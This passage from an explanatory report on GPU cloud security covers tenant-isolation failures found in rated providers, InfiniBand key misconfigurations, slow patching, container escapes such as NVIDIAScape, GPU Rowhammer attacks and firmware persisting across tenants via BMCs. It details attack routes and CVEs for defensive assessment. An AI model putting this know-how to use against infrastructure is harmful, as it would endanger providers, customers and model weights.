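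Nanos and colleagues demonstrated code execution only between their own two tenants. The rest follows from how inference works, and they describe the altered answers as a possibility. Their reasoning is convincing, and it also applies to any model that a frontier developer licenses to another company to serve. The models in this case were open, so an attacker would have had no secret weights to steal, but the prompts and the customers' own computers were at risk.

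### A dashboard that hid what its key could read

A second provider used two common open-source programs, Prometheus and Grafana, to give customers charts of their clusters' performance. Prometheus collects and stores measurements, and Grafana requests them and draws the charts. Grafana needs a key for those requests, and the key's permissions determine what it can fetch.

The testers had rented four servers, but their dashboard also showed a machine that belonged to someone else. They reported the error, and the provider corrected the display. They then found that Grafana was still using a key that could read every tenant's data. The provider had separated the tenants only on the screen, so anyone could bypass the separation by using the key to query Prometheus directly. The testers did this and received data about all the other tenants, including banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions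 and the country's national intelligence agency. Nanos and colleagues report that the provider fixed the exposure of the agency's information within a week and that they verified the fix.

The key gave access to GPU usage data, storage use by directory, project and container names, request counts for inference servers, and data from firewalls and switches. Some tenants were resellers, and the key exposed their customers too. This information would help an intruder choose a target, but it doesn't include model weights or prompts, so the case is less serious than remote code execution.

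It could also give away research secrets. A rival that saw 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs running one job for 60 days could estimate the computing power behind a new model. At roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per GPU and an assumed 40% efficiency, the job would have used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The project's name might reveal what the job was for.

The remedy is to give each tenant's dashboard a key that can read only that tenant's data, and to have the data store check the key. A mistake in the charts would then produce an empty panel instead of showing another tenant's data. The provider would have to manage many keys instead of one, which may be why it used a single key.

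### Keys on the InfiniBand network

In two other cases, providers had misconfigured InfiniBand keys. A central program called the subnet manager configures an InfiniBand network. A related service, the subnet administrator, provides a directory of which machines are connected and how to reach them. Three kinds of key are relevant here.

Every ordinary packet carries a partition key, or P_Key, and a receiving machine that doesn't belong to that partition drops the packet. Of the key's 16 bits, 15 identify the partition and one indicates full or limited membership. Full members can communicate with everyone in the partition, while limited members can communicate only with full members. A provider can therefore make all tenants limited members of a common partition, so that they can reach central services but not each other.

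A switch drops any request to change its settings that doesn't carry the right management key (M_Key). If no M_Key is set, a tenant with root on one server might be able to reconfigure shared equipment.

The subnet administrator uses the SA_Key to identify trusted requests. According to Nvidia's *Appendix* on security features, a request with the correct key is trusted, and one with a wrong key is dropped and reported. A request whose key is zero is untrusted but not automatically forbidden. An optional setting, off by default, restricts what untrusted machines may request.

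In the first case, the provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default partition active. The testers queried the directory with a standard diagnostic tool and got back 532 hostnames and endpoints. The names revealed other customers and some of the provider's internal partitions. The testers stopped there, without reading anything stored on the machines, and told the provider to remove the default partition key and change the SA_Key. But full members of the same partition can normally send each other traffic, so an attacker could have looked for weak services on those machines.

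This case seems to be older than the 2026 tests. Nanos and colleagues write that they had already published a finding about visible endpoints after testing a provider in November 2025. In April 2026, the provider's marketing team twice asked them to remove or rephrase it, because it might harm the brand and because engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the test date, which it had given as December. The provider had a fair point that readers might mistake an old flaw for a current one, though its complaint also confirms that the flaw was real.

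In the second case, the testers had four servers and could find 80 machines on the network. Their servers were correctly full members of their own partition, but they were also full members of the default partition, which contained every machine. The provider had also set no M_Key, which may have contributed. A strict M_Key setting can block the management packets that tools use to map a network, and InfiniBand devices don't apply partition keys to those packets. The settings also didn't work for the customer, whose four servers couldn't reach one another in a basic connection test.

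Mistakes like this are easy to make. Nvidia's *APPENDIX—Skyway Multi-PKEY Configuration With Traffic Isolation* gives a sample configuration for a device that links InfiniBand to Ethernet. The sample makes every network adapter a full member of the default partition, then restricts membership of a second partition. If an operator copied it to a shared cloud without further changes, tenants isolated in the second partition could still communicate through the default one. Nothing suggests that this provider did so, but the result would look similar.

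The provider told the testers that it hadn't finished preparing the cluster for production and had left out the M_Key in the rush to hand over the machines. That may well be true, so the case can't show how the provider treats paying customers. But customers are in a hurry too. In theCUBE's interview *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, Nanos described rapid delivery of capacity as essential to the economics of neoclouds. A provider that skips a security step for a reviewer who will look for it might also skip it for a customer who wants to start training quickly.

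The provider had also set up shared root access across the servers in the same cluster, and one of its own keys gave access to all of them without a password. Anyone who stole that key would have had root access to every server, a weakness that InfiniBand keys could not fix.

Nvidia acknowledges that operators underuse these protections because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. It now offers ready-made security profiles, which it says cut setup time from hours or days to minutes. One profile is for single-tenant networks. Another is for shared bare-metal clouds and separates tenants with partition keys, and a stricter version adds full protection of the management keys. The profiles should prevent many simple errors, provided the operator chooses the right one and applies it before the first tenant arrives.

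### How far behind providers run on updates

In the Kubernetes case, a bad design allowed remote code execution because the software was old. Much better-known companies also ran outdated versions. Nanos and colleagues published results for CoreWeave, Azure (then rated Gold) and an unnamed provider rated Bronze.

In the comparison with CoreWeave, Azure's Nvidia GPU driver was older than the minimum version in both environments the testers examined, one running Slurm and the other Kubernetes, although Azure's Kubernetes service met the minimums for two components that start containers. In the comparison with the Bronze provider, Azure passed all four checks shown, while the Bronze provider failed them all because it ran outdated versions of CUDA (Nvidia's software for programming GPUs), Docker, the container program runc and the firmware of its network cards. Its version of Docker had a known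 flaw that let a malicious container run code as root on the host when someone copied files to or from the container.

A hyperscaler can therefore fall behind a neocloud on a basic check, so a company's category is a poor guide to its patching. But an old version number doesn't prove that an attacker could get in. Some vendors add security fixes to an old version without changing its number, and a flaw that lets a program escape from its container matters less on a server with only one tenant. The comparison also covers only a few components at particular moments, so it can't establish that CoreWeave's security is better than Azure's overall.

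More worryingly, the testers observed that only a handful of the neoclouds they tested had an automated system for following security bulletins. The others mostly updated on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. RAND's limits are 21 days for security updates at SL2 and seven days for critical ones at SL3. Even if every fix were ready on the day of publication, a provider that updates everything every 30 days would miss the 21-day limit for about 30% of vulnerabilities and the seven-day limit for about 77%, assuming vulnerabilities appear at an even rate.

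Providers have a reason to delay replacing a GPU driver, because it usually means stopping the work on that server, which can hold up an entire training run. Customers who pay by the hour don't welcome the interruption. They also have little power to demand better service while GPUs are scarce. In Kantrowitz's *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*, Nanos describes a market in which providers can succeed without serving customers particularly well.

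It isn't clear how quickly the problem is growing. In August, SemiAnalysis counted the CVEs published each quarter for five pieces of software that it uses in its tests, including Nvidia's GPU driver, Kubernetes and Docker, and found no clear increase from AI-assisted bug hunting. It did find a surge across Nvidia's and AMD's AI software, but thought heavier use and faster change were more likely causes than AI-assisted bug hunting. By 30 November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) listed rising CVE counts among their main concerns in *Cybersecurity Monday*. If that rise continues, a monthly patch cycle will leave more known flaws open at any given time.

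### Whether these providers are typical

The individual findings are fairly reliable. The testers used standard tools and known flaws, demonstrated the worst failure on their own tenants, and checked many of the repairs. It's hard to see how they could have misread 532 hostnames, or why a provider would spend months fixing a problem that didn't exist.

We can't tell from these findings how common such failures are. Nanos and colleagues leave most of the providers unnamed and don't say how many had each flaw. They describe cross-tenant code execution at one provider. Even if they had looked for it equally hard at all 25, and the 25 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1% to 20%. Probably neither condition holds. The providers knew they were dealing with a reviewer, and some may have offered their best cluster, which would make the sector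 look safer than it is, while others handed over an unfinished one, which would make it look less safe.

SemiAnalysis also has commercial interests. It sells data and research about neoclouds, as well as consulting that includes technical checks for investors, and alarming findings attract readers to both. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) stated in the first edition of the rating, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, that none of the firm's income from clients depended on its ratings. Scott reports that SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, has disclosed a personal investment in Fluidstack, but doesn't say where Patel disclosed it. ClusterMAX 3.0 lists Fluidstack as "Unavailable", so the investment doesn't appear to have led to a good rating. SemiAnalysis also reported that it had not found a general rise in CVEs, even though it had expected one and a rise would have made a better story.

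Providers have said little in public about the specific failures. CoreWeave welcomes the ratings, and its *Building for What's Next* calls such reports "live audits of our engineering judgment". Its platform avoids the worst design found in the tests. CoreWeave runs customers' Kubernetes workloads on whole physical servers without a hypervisor and uses the DPU in each server to keep customers' networks apart. Someone who escapes from a container there gains access to a server that the same customer already controls. However, the design depends heavily on the DPU, and the provider has to change the BlueField default that lets a server administer its own card. Nanos and colleagues do not name CoreWeave in reporting any isolation failure, but this is only mildly reassuring because they name few providers.

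### What carries over to a whole rented site

ClusterMAX, by Nanos and colleagues, rates managed clusters, but frontier developers reportedly rent whole bare-metal clusters. The ratings exclude customers who install their own system images. Their ideal reader is a start-up founder with plenty of money for computing but no experience managing a fleet of servers. A frontier developer has specialists for that and would probably not accept the Kubernetes cluster described above.

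Some of the failures would disappear on a site with one customer, and others would move to systems that the developer doesn't run:

| Weakness in the tests | On a bare-metal site with one customer |
|---|---|
| Tenants share a Kubernetes control plane | Disappears if the developer runs its own |
| A monitoring key reads every tenant's data | Remains if the provider collects measurements from all its sites in one system |
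| Partition keys let tenants find each other | Disappears if the network is physically separate, remains if the provider divides a larger network |
| No M_Key | Remains, because an intruder on one server could try to change the network for the rest |
| The provider's own key opens every server | Disappears if the developer removes the key and keeps the provider out of its operating system |
| Outdated software | The developer can update the operating system and drivers but usually depends on the provider for switches and firmware |
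| An intruder changes a model's answers | Remains wherever another company serves the model |

A customer's isolation depends more on how the network is wired than on whether the contract says "dedicated". A provider might give one customer a whole data hall but connect that hall's network to the one next door, with only partition keys separating them, or use one management network for all its sites. A developer that wants full separation needs to ask for its own switches and management systems and check that it got them.

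When a developer rents a whole site, the provider can also become less careful about security inside it. Nvidia's profile for single-tenant networks assumes there are no other tenants to keep out, so an operator may see no need for stricter settings. But a frontier developer may have researchers, outside contractors, experimental AI agents and public-facing servers on the same site, and it needs to keep them separate. If an intruder gets in through one of these, shared root access or a missing M_Key could help them move from a minor experiment to the servers that hold the model weights. RAND's SL3 rule against sharing machines with other organisations doesn't address this risk, since everyone on the site works for the same organisation.

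AI labs were also among the customers whose information the testers could see. Nanos and colleagues don't name the labs or say whether any was a frontier developer. But at least some AI developers were sharing infrastructure with unrelated customers in 2026. Even a developer that keeps its main training runs on private sites may rent a small shared cluster for an experiment, or buy data and evaluations from a start-up that uses one. That cluster might hold sensitive material such as a training method or an early checkpoint, protected by whatever isolation the smaller customer gets.

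## Laboratory attacks on the barriers between tenants

The ClusterMAX testers relied on flaws that others had already published. The original experiments show why a barrier between tenants fails and how far an attacker can get when it does. Attacks on the software that connects containers to GPUs have worked against live services, and against rented machines months after Nvidia fixed the flaw. Attacks that flip bits in a GPU's memory are newer, and researchers have shown them only on types of card that frontier developers are unlikely to rent for their main work.

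### Containers, virtual machines and GPUs

All the containers on a server share one kernel, which hides each container's files and processes from the others and limits how much memory and processor time each can use. The kernel has full control of the machine and accepts more than 300 kinds of request from containers. A bug in how it handles any of them can give a tenant control of the whole server, including other tenants' work.

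An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor, which normally accepts far fewer kinds of request than a kernel does. Hypervisors also have flaws, and Nanos and colleagues call it bad design to separate tenants on a shared server with virtual machines alone, though they consider containers alone worse.

Giving a container access to a GPU adds privileged software to the boundary between the container and its host. The container sends commands to Nvidia's driver, much of which runs in the host's kernel with full kernel privileges. The Nvidia Container Toolkit connects each new container to the driver and the GPU, and part of the toolkit runs as root on the host.

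The GPU can also read and write the server's main memory without going through the processor (direct memory access). A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which memory each device can reach, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. If the operator leaves the IOMMU off, an attacker who controls the GPU may be able to reach all of the server's memory.

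When a provider assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, the driver and the toolkit usually run inside that virtual machine, so a flaw in either doesn't by itself expose other tenants.

### Wiz's break-ins at three AI platforms

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, spent about a year testing these barriers on live services. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes their work on Hugging Face (where people share models and datasets), Replicate (which runs models for its customers) and SAP AI Core (the AI service of SAP, a business-software company). The researchers uploaded malicious models, using the fact that some common model formats can carry code that runs when a service loads the file. They then broke out of their containers and moved through the rest of the service.

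The Wiz researchers reached other customers' data on all three platforms. One of them, Hillai Ben-Sasson, said in an interview before a conference talk that they had accessed "millions of confidential AI artifacts", including models, datasets and code. That count is Wiz's own, and Wiz sells cloud security. The basic finding seems solid, though, since all three providers worked with Wiz to fix the problems.

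Wiz chose the three platforms, so its success at all of them can't be used to estimate how many others would have failed. None was a neocloud renting out clusters, but an inference provider that runs customers' models on rented GPUs faces the same problem, because it has to run files it didn't write. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's technology chief, concluded that containers were too easily misconfigured and too often flawed to be a secure barrier between tenants.

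### NVIDIAScape

Wiz also examined the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which many of these services use. In 2024 it disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw that let a container take over its host. In May 2025 it reported a similar flaw, CVE-2025-23266, to Nvidia at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains how the second flaw worked.

When a container starts, the toolkit runs a small helper program on the host to prepare access to the GPU. The helper runs as root because it has to make changes that the container must not be able to make. Customers can attach settings to the container images they supply, and the toolkit passed these settings to the helper unfiltered. On Linux, some such settings can make a program load extra code when it starts. An attacker could therefore supply an image that made the helper load the attacker's code, which then ran as root on the host, outside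 the container. Wiz demonstrated the attack with an image whose definition was three lines long.

On a server where only containers separate customers, the attacker could then read, steal or change every other customer's data and models. *CVE-2025-23266*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw critical, at 9.0 out of 10.

Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July 2025. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit prevents settings in the customer's container from reaching the helper, and operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could switch the helper off. Nvidia's GPU Operator also includes the toolkit. Wiz lists GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.1 as affected, while TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) lists versions up to 25.3.0. Both give 1.17.7 as the last affected version of the toolkit,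 so operators can check the toolkit version instead.

An attack on this flaw arrives inside the container image, so a firewall doesn't protect the server. Wiz warns that an attacker could trick an engineer into running a malicious image or plant one in a repository that the engineer already uses. Even a developer with a whole cluster to itself was therefore exposed if it ran the old toolkit and used outside images.

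Nobody knows whether criminals or states have used the flaw. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), includes an assessment that the American cybersecurity agency CISA made on 18 July 2025, three days after the bulletin. It lists no exploitation, but it does not cover the following year. Later attacks might also have gone unnoticed, because an intruder with root on the host can delete the logs.

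The flaw was still exploitable nine to twelve months after the fix, when it made possible the container escapes in the 2026 ClusterMAX tests. RAND's SL2 allows 21 days to apply a fix. Nanos and colleagues ran a test image containing harmless code that left a marker if the helper loaded it. They give one example, from a machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU.

The escapes gave the testers root only on the surrounding virtual machine, which limited the damage. The testers didn't try to break out of the virtual machine, so the test doesn't show whether it would have stopped an attacker who did. In the same article, Nanos and colleagues list break-outs from virtual machines among their results, but they don't say where or how they achieved them.

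The case for giving each customer a separate virtual machine therefore rests more on its design than on these tests. The case is still strong, because an attacker who escapes a container needs a second, different flaw to reach another tenant. The virtual machine gives less protection to the customer whose container failed. If it also holds that customer's cluster credentials or another team's checkpoints, an attacker with root can take them without escaping the virtual machine.

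### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

Software flaws can be patched, but some weaknesses are in the memory chips themselves. Memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program rapidly accesses one row many thousands of times, charge can leak from the rows next to it until some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to change. Researchers have used it against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

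Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, extended the attack to Nvidia GPUs. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that some clouds also rent out. They hammered each of four memory banks for about 30 hours and found eight bits in total that they could flip.

Flipping a single bit can ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with a five-bit exponent, which sets the number's magnitude. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>), so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The error then spreads through the rest of the calculation. In the experiment, one such flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image-recognition model, from 80% to less than 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories.

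Lin and colleagues tried four of the eight flips on five image models. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit and wrecked every model, while the other two hit less important bits and had almost no effect. The attacker couldn't choose which weight to damage, but across the five models, eight attempts were enough on average to remove more than 99% of the accuracy.

The attack needed several conditions:

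- The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the victim's data stayed in memory between turns.
- The memory manager immediately reused any space that a program gave up, so the attacker could steer the victim's weights into a weak spot.
- Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors, was off. Operators often leave it off on these cards because it uses about 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3–10% in the tests.

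This experiment would be of little use for quietly sabotaging a model, because any developer would notice a model that had stopped working. The GPUHammer paper cites earlier work that used bit flips to plant backdoors in models on ordinary processors. A backdoor would be much harder to notice, but the paper doesn't demonstrate planting one on a GPU.

Nvidia responded to GPUHammer by advising customers to turn on ECC, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported. ECC stopped the attack because it can repair a single flipped bit.

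### From a flipped bit to control of the server

Later attacks targeted the GPU's page tables instead of a model's weights. Page tables record which part of memory each program may use. An attacker who can make an entry point to the page tables themselves can rewrite the other entries, and then read or change anything in the GPU's memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) demonstrated this on GDDR6 cards and extended the attack to take over the whole computer, even with the IOMMU on.

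The IOMMU didn't stop the attack because it has to let the GPU access some of the driver's memory. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attackers used the GPU to corrupt data there, which triggered previously unknown bugs in the driver and gave them root access to the computer. They also extracted secret keys from Nvidia's cryptography library. Two other attacks from the same period, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also gained root access, but only with the IOMMU off. ECC blocked all three attacks.

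It stopped being enough in August 2026, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to hammer memory much harder. Earlier attacks used decoy rows to overload the memory's built-in defence, and hammered them as much as the rows beside the target. GPUThor concentrates on the rows beside the target and hits them up to 6.6 times as hard. With ECC off, it produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer on the same model, and more than 377,000 per gigabyte on an RTX A5000.

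At that rate, some flips fall close together. ECC on these cards protects memory in 16-byte blocks. It can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but it may treat three as one and change the wrong bit without reporting an error. Across four cards, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips.

With ECC on, the researchers' A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error killed every program on the card and forced a reset. The card flagged itself as defective within 18 hours. The researchers estimate that an attacker could keep such a machine out of service for more than a fifth of the time.

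They also gained root on the computer with ECC on. One triple flip was enough, even with the IOMMU on. Double flips worked only with the IOMMU off, because the attacker had to finish in the roughly 10 milliseconds before the driver shut the card down. Finding usable bits took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

Lin and colleagues used only their own A6000, with no other tenant on the machine, to test whether the attack gives root with ECC on. They had rented the other three card models from a cloud provider that gave customers no way to turn ECC on. At least one provider was therefore renting out vulnerable cards without the main recommended defence, and the researchers notified it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) overstated these results by saying that the attack gives root on all four cards with ECC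 on.

| Attack | Vulnerable cards | Conditions | Measured effect | Data-centre GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Shared card, ECC off | 8 flips, at least two of which could ruin an image model | No flips on an A100 |
| GDDRHammer, GeForge | RTX A6000 | ECC and IOMMU off | Root on the computer | Not shown |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | ECC off, IOMMU on | Root on the computer, stolen keys | Not shown |
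| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | ECC off on all four, also on for the A6000 | 72,000–377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off, crashes and root with it on | No flips on an A10, A30, L4 or L40 |

Nvidia now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors, and reviewing how customers share GPUs. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, summarised this advice for its members and added that a driver update alone doesn't solve the problem. GPUThor has no CVE, so a provider that only checks its software against CVE lists could miss it.

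Monitoring should catch clumsy attacks, since they cause a sudden rise in corrected errors. However, Lin and colleagues found that the error counter largely stops counting after a few thousand, and that a triple flip doesn't trigger the card's procedure for retiring damaged memory.

### Whether the attacks reach frontier clusters

The GPUs in large training clusters, such as Nvidia's H100, use stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. None of these experiments flipped a bit in HBM. GPUHammer failed on an A100, and GPUThor failed on an A30, the only HBM card its researchers tried.

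These tests were small. GPUThor tested one gigabyte on each of the extra cards, using hammering patterns it had developed for a different kind of memory. HBM isn't immune in principle. GPUHammer cites tests on special equipment in which bits in HBM2, an older generation, began to flip after about 20,000 accesses to a row, compared with about 12,300 for the weakest bit on the A6000.

Newer data-centre GPUs have further protection. The memory chips in the H100 and its successors have built-in error correction, which repairs single bit flips before they become visible. From the A100 onwards, Nvidia's data-centre cards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder for one tenant to crash another's work. Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip could still get past the A100's error correction and give an attacker root access. Their argument about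 the error correction is reasonable, but it depends on the attacker being able to flip bits on an A100 in the first place.

Renting whole servers probably protects frontier developers more than the type of memory does. GPUHammer can affect another tenant's data only if both tenants' data is in the same memory bank, and a developer that rents whole servers shares no memory with other tenants. Where tenants do share a card, the provider can keep their data apart with Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG), which divides the card's memory between them. Gaining root also matters less where the customer already has it. But an untrusted program that the developer runs on its own cluster, such as a downloaded package, could still do more harm if it gained root.

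These papers don't show how many providers let strangers share a vulnerable card, or whether anyone has attacked such a card. TechSpot wrote in 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting GPUHammer, but this is hard to verify because a flipped bit can look like an ordinary hardware fault. The GPUThor team planned to publish its code on 15 November 2026, which would make the attack much easier to copy.

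Attacks are also improving quickly. Nvidia's advice to turn on ECC was sound in July 2025 but insufficient 13 months later. Frontier developers sign contracts for five or six years, so a few failed attacks on HBM in 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence that a cluster will be secure in its later years.

### Leaks through shared GPUs and their links

Tenants who share hardware can also learn about each other without changing anything. The simplest leak happens when a GPU doesn't clear its memory between programs. Lin and colleagues cite *LeftoverLocals*, in which Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) recovered a language model's responses from data left in GPU memory.

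Side channels are less direct. Two programs that share a cache or a link slow each other down, so one can time its own work to infer what the other is doing. According to the GPUThor paper's survey of earlier work, researchers have used such channels to recover pixels, model parameters and other sensitive information. One cited study, *NVBleed* (2025), concerns the links between Nvidia GPUs, and another casts doubt on how well MIG isolates tenants from each other. The survey doesn't give the chips or the leak rates, so it supports only the general claim that these leaks exist. In the GPUHammer experiment on the A6000, how often a bit flipped depended partly on the data around it. An attacker might therefore be able to infer another tenant's data from the flips, but the experiment didn't test this.

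A slow leak would be a poor way to steal a terabyte of weights, but it could still reveal an encryption key or the structure of a new model. The attacker must share a GPU, or at least a link, with the victim, which a frontier developer avoids by renting whole racks. Customers have more reason to question a provider that divides one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks between several of them, because the GPUs in a rack exchange data through shared switches.

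## Firmware that outlasts a tenant

Renting a whole server keeps strangers off it only while the lease lasts. Afterwards the provider normally wipes the disk, reinstalls the operating system and rents the machine to someone else. This removes whatever the first tenant left on the disk, but it doesn't change the software that a GPU server stores in about half a dozen other places. The start-up firmware (UEFI), which runs before the operating system, has its own memory chip, and so does the BMC. The DPU has a complete operating system. Network cards, disks and GPUs run smaller programs stored on the devices themselves.

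An attacker could therefore rent a server for a few hours, alter its firmware, hand it back and wait for the next tenant. The BMC is probably the best place to hide the change. Eclypsium, which sells firmware-security tools, says a BMC can read the server's files and memory and send data to an outside network. Security software runs in the server's operating system, above the BMC, and can't easily monitor what the BMC does.

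### From tenant A to tenant B

Eclypsium tested this on SoftLayer, IBM's bare-metal cloud, and published the result in February 2019 under the name Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a Supermicro server and made a harmless one-bit change to a comment in the BMC firmware so they could recognise the altered copy. They also added an extra administrator account to the BMC. They then returned the server and requested machines from a different customer account until they got one with the same serial number. They had picked a data centre with few servers of that type to make this easier.

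IBM's process had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware in place. It had also left the BMC's logs and root password unchanged. Tenant B could read the logs to learn what tenant A had been doing, and the password could help tenant A get back in.

| Where tenant A could leave something | After a disk wipe and reinstallation | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Files and programs on the disk | Erased | The wipe |
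| Extra BMC accounts | Erased at SoftLayer | A reset of the BMC's accounts |
| BMC root password and logs | Remained at SoftLayer | A new password and deleted logs |
| BMC firmware | Remained at SoftLayer | Reflashing (overwriting it with the maker's copy) |
| UEFI | Remains | Reflashing |
| DPU operating system and firmware | Remain | Reinstalling and reflashing the DPU |
| Firmware of network cards, disks and GPUs | Remains | Reflashing each device |

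Of the components in the table, Eclypsium tested only the BMC. It names UEFI, disks and network cards as other places where malicious code could hide. The table includes GPUs because they also store firmware, but none of the cases below involves an altered GPU.

IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. IBM announced measures that included erasing the BMC's logs and regenerating its passwords. The Register (2019) reported that IBM had found no sign of malicious use, but this is weak reassurance because the researchers' altered firmware had gone through IBM's process without being removed.

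Cloudborne is old and concerns one provider, but it covers the whole route by which altered firmware passes from one customer to the next. In 2026, Nanos and colleagues listed reusing machines without provisioning them from scratch as a common bad design, but they didn't report an experiment in which altered firmware reached another tenant.

### Getting past the BMC's login

A tenant can reach a BMC over the management network, if the provider has left it open, or from inside the server. Eclypsium points out that the standard internal channels require no login, so a program with root on the server can send the BMC commands. The main remaining obstacle to installing malicious firmware is the BMC's check for the maker's digital signature. Researchers have repeatedly defeated both the network login and the signature check.

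The best-known login flaw, CVE-2024-54085, is in MegaRAC, BMC software that AMI supplies to server makers. SecurityWeek reports that AMI's BMCs are in millions of devices from makers including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025 in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, reporting that it lets an attacker skip the login and create an administrator account. Eclypsium confirmed it on a physical HPE Cray XD670, on emulated Asus firmware and, through code analysis alone, on an ASRock Rack device. SecurityWeek also lists Lenovo servers as affected.

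An attacker could use the flaw to install malware, alter firmware, destroy a motherboard or make a server restart endlessly. The attacker might also send the same commands from one BMC to every other BMC on the management network. Eclypsium found about 1,000 possibly vulnerable BMCs on the public internet. The attack also works through a connection inside the server, and this route matters more for a bare-metal cloud because each tenant already has root on a server.

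Eclypsium knew of no attacks using the flaw in March, but on 25 June 2025 CISA (2025) added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Federal agencies had until 16 July to make the required fixes, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. CISA's notice doesn't identify the attackers or victims, so we don't know whether anyone used the flaw against a GPU cloud.

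### Three rounds of fixes at Supermicro

Supermicro's servers are common in GPU clouds, and the main research on them concerns how the BMC checks firmware signatures. Nvidia's security researchers found the first flaw, CVE-2024-10237, which Supermicro fixed in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) explains the design error behind it. The BMC calculates a fingerprint of the signed parts of a new firmware image and compares it with the maker's signature. But it relied on a table inside the image to identify those parts, and an attacker could edit that table. The attacker could put genuine firmware in an unused part of the image, point the table to it so that the check passed, and put their own code where the BMC would run it.

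Ivanov works for Binarly, another firmware-security company, which got around the January 2025 fix (CVE-2025-7937) and found a similar flaw in boards with a different version of the check (CVE-2025-6198). Supermicro fixed both flaws, and Binarly got around those fixes too (CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007). In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) judges that the January 2026 fixes work, a year after the first attempt. Binarly tested two boards, the X12STW-F and the X13SEM-F. Supermicro's list of affected boards is longer and includes several from the newer X14 generation.

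The X13SEM-F also had a hardware root of trust, a protected starting point for checking that a computer runs only approved code. On this board, it covered only the bootloader, the first program to run, so the BMC still started the researchers' altered kernel. Even with the final fixes, Supermicro hadn't replaced its signing keys, and the X13SEM-F's new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with root access might bypass them.

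All these attacks require administrator rights on the BMC, which helps explain why Supermicro scored the September 2025 flaws at 7.2 out of 10. That requirement may not be much of an obstacle on bare metal. Cloudborne showed that an ordinary customer could become a BMC administrator, and a provider that leaves the internal channels open may let every tenant do the same.

At least one neocloud looks for such flaws itself. Supermicro credits CoreWeave's red team, which attacks systems to test them, with finding another BMC flaw. Lutra Security's *Supermicro BMC's SMTP service contains a command injection vulnerability* (2026) lists the affected server as the AS-2115HS-TNR and warns that the BMC could be permanently compromised. Exploiting this flaw also requires administrator rights.

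### Passwords that stay with the machine

Attackers may not need a new flaw if they can guess the password. In May 2026, researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet that accepted IPMI, an old management protocol. About two-thirds of them sent data derived from a password before login, so an attacker could test guesses offline without causing failed logins. This behaviour is part of the protocol's design, and Dell says there is no patch, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026).

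Supermicro now gives each server's BMC its own factory password, but the password is always ten capital letters. Eight GPUs could try all of the roughly 141 trillion combinations in about an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). Lava recovered the factory passwords of both machines it tested at an American bare-metal GPU provider, which then closed the exposure. A tenant who has recovered a factory password could use it after leaving if the provider hasn't changed it and the tenant can still reach the BMC.

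Private management networks are safer, but the BMCs on them often have the same weaknesses. In August 2026, the security researcher HD Moore presented 123 BMC vulnerabilities in products from eight vendors. Most of the vulnerabilities had no patch at the time. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that, counting these new flaws, an attacker could easily get into about one in three BMCs on internal networks. The estimate comes from networks that belong to customers of Moore's company, runZero, so it may not hold for neoclouds.

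### When the tenant is the DPU's administrator

A DPU can keep tenants apart only if they can't administer it themselves, which depends on the card's mode. Nvidia's *Modes of Operation* describes three modes for the BlueField cards:

| Mode | What the card does | Server's administrator | Default on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | Acts as a network card, with its own processor unused | Trusted | SuperNIC models |
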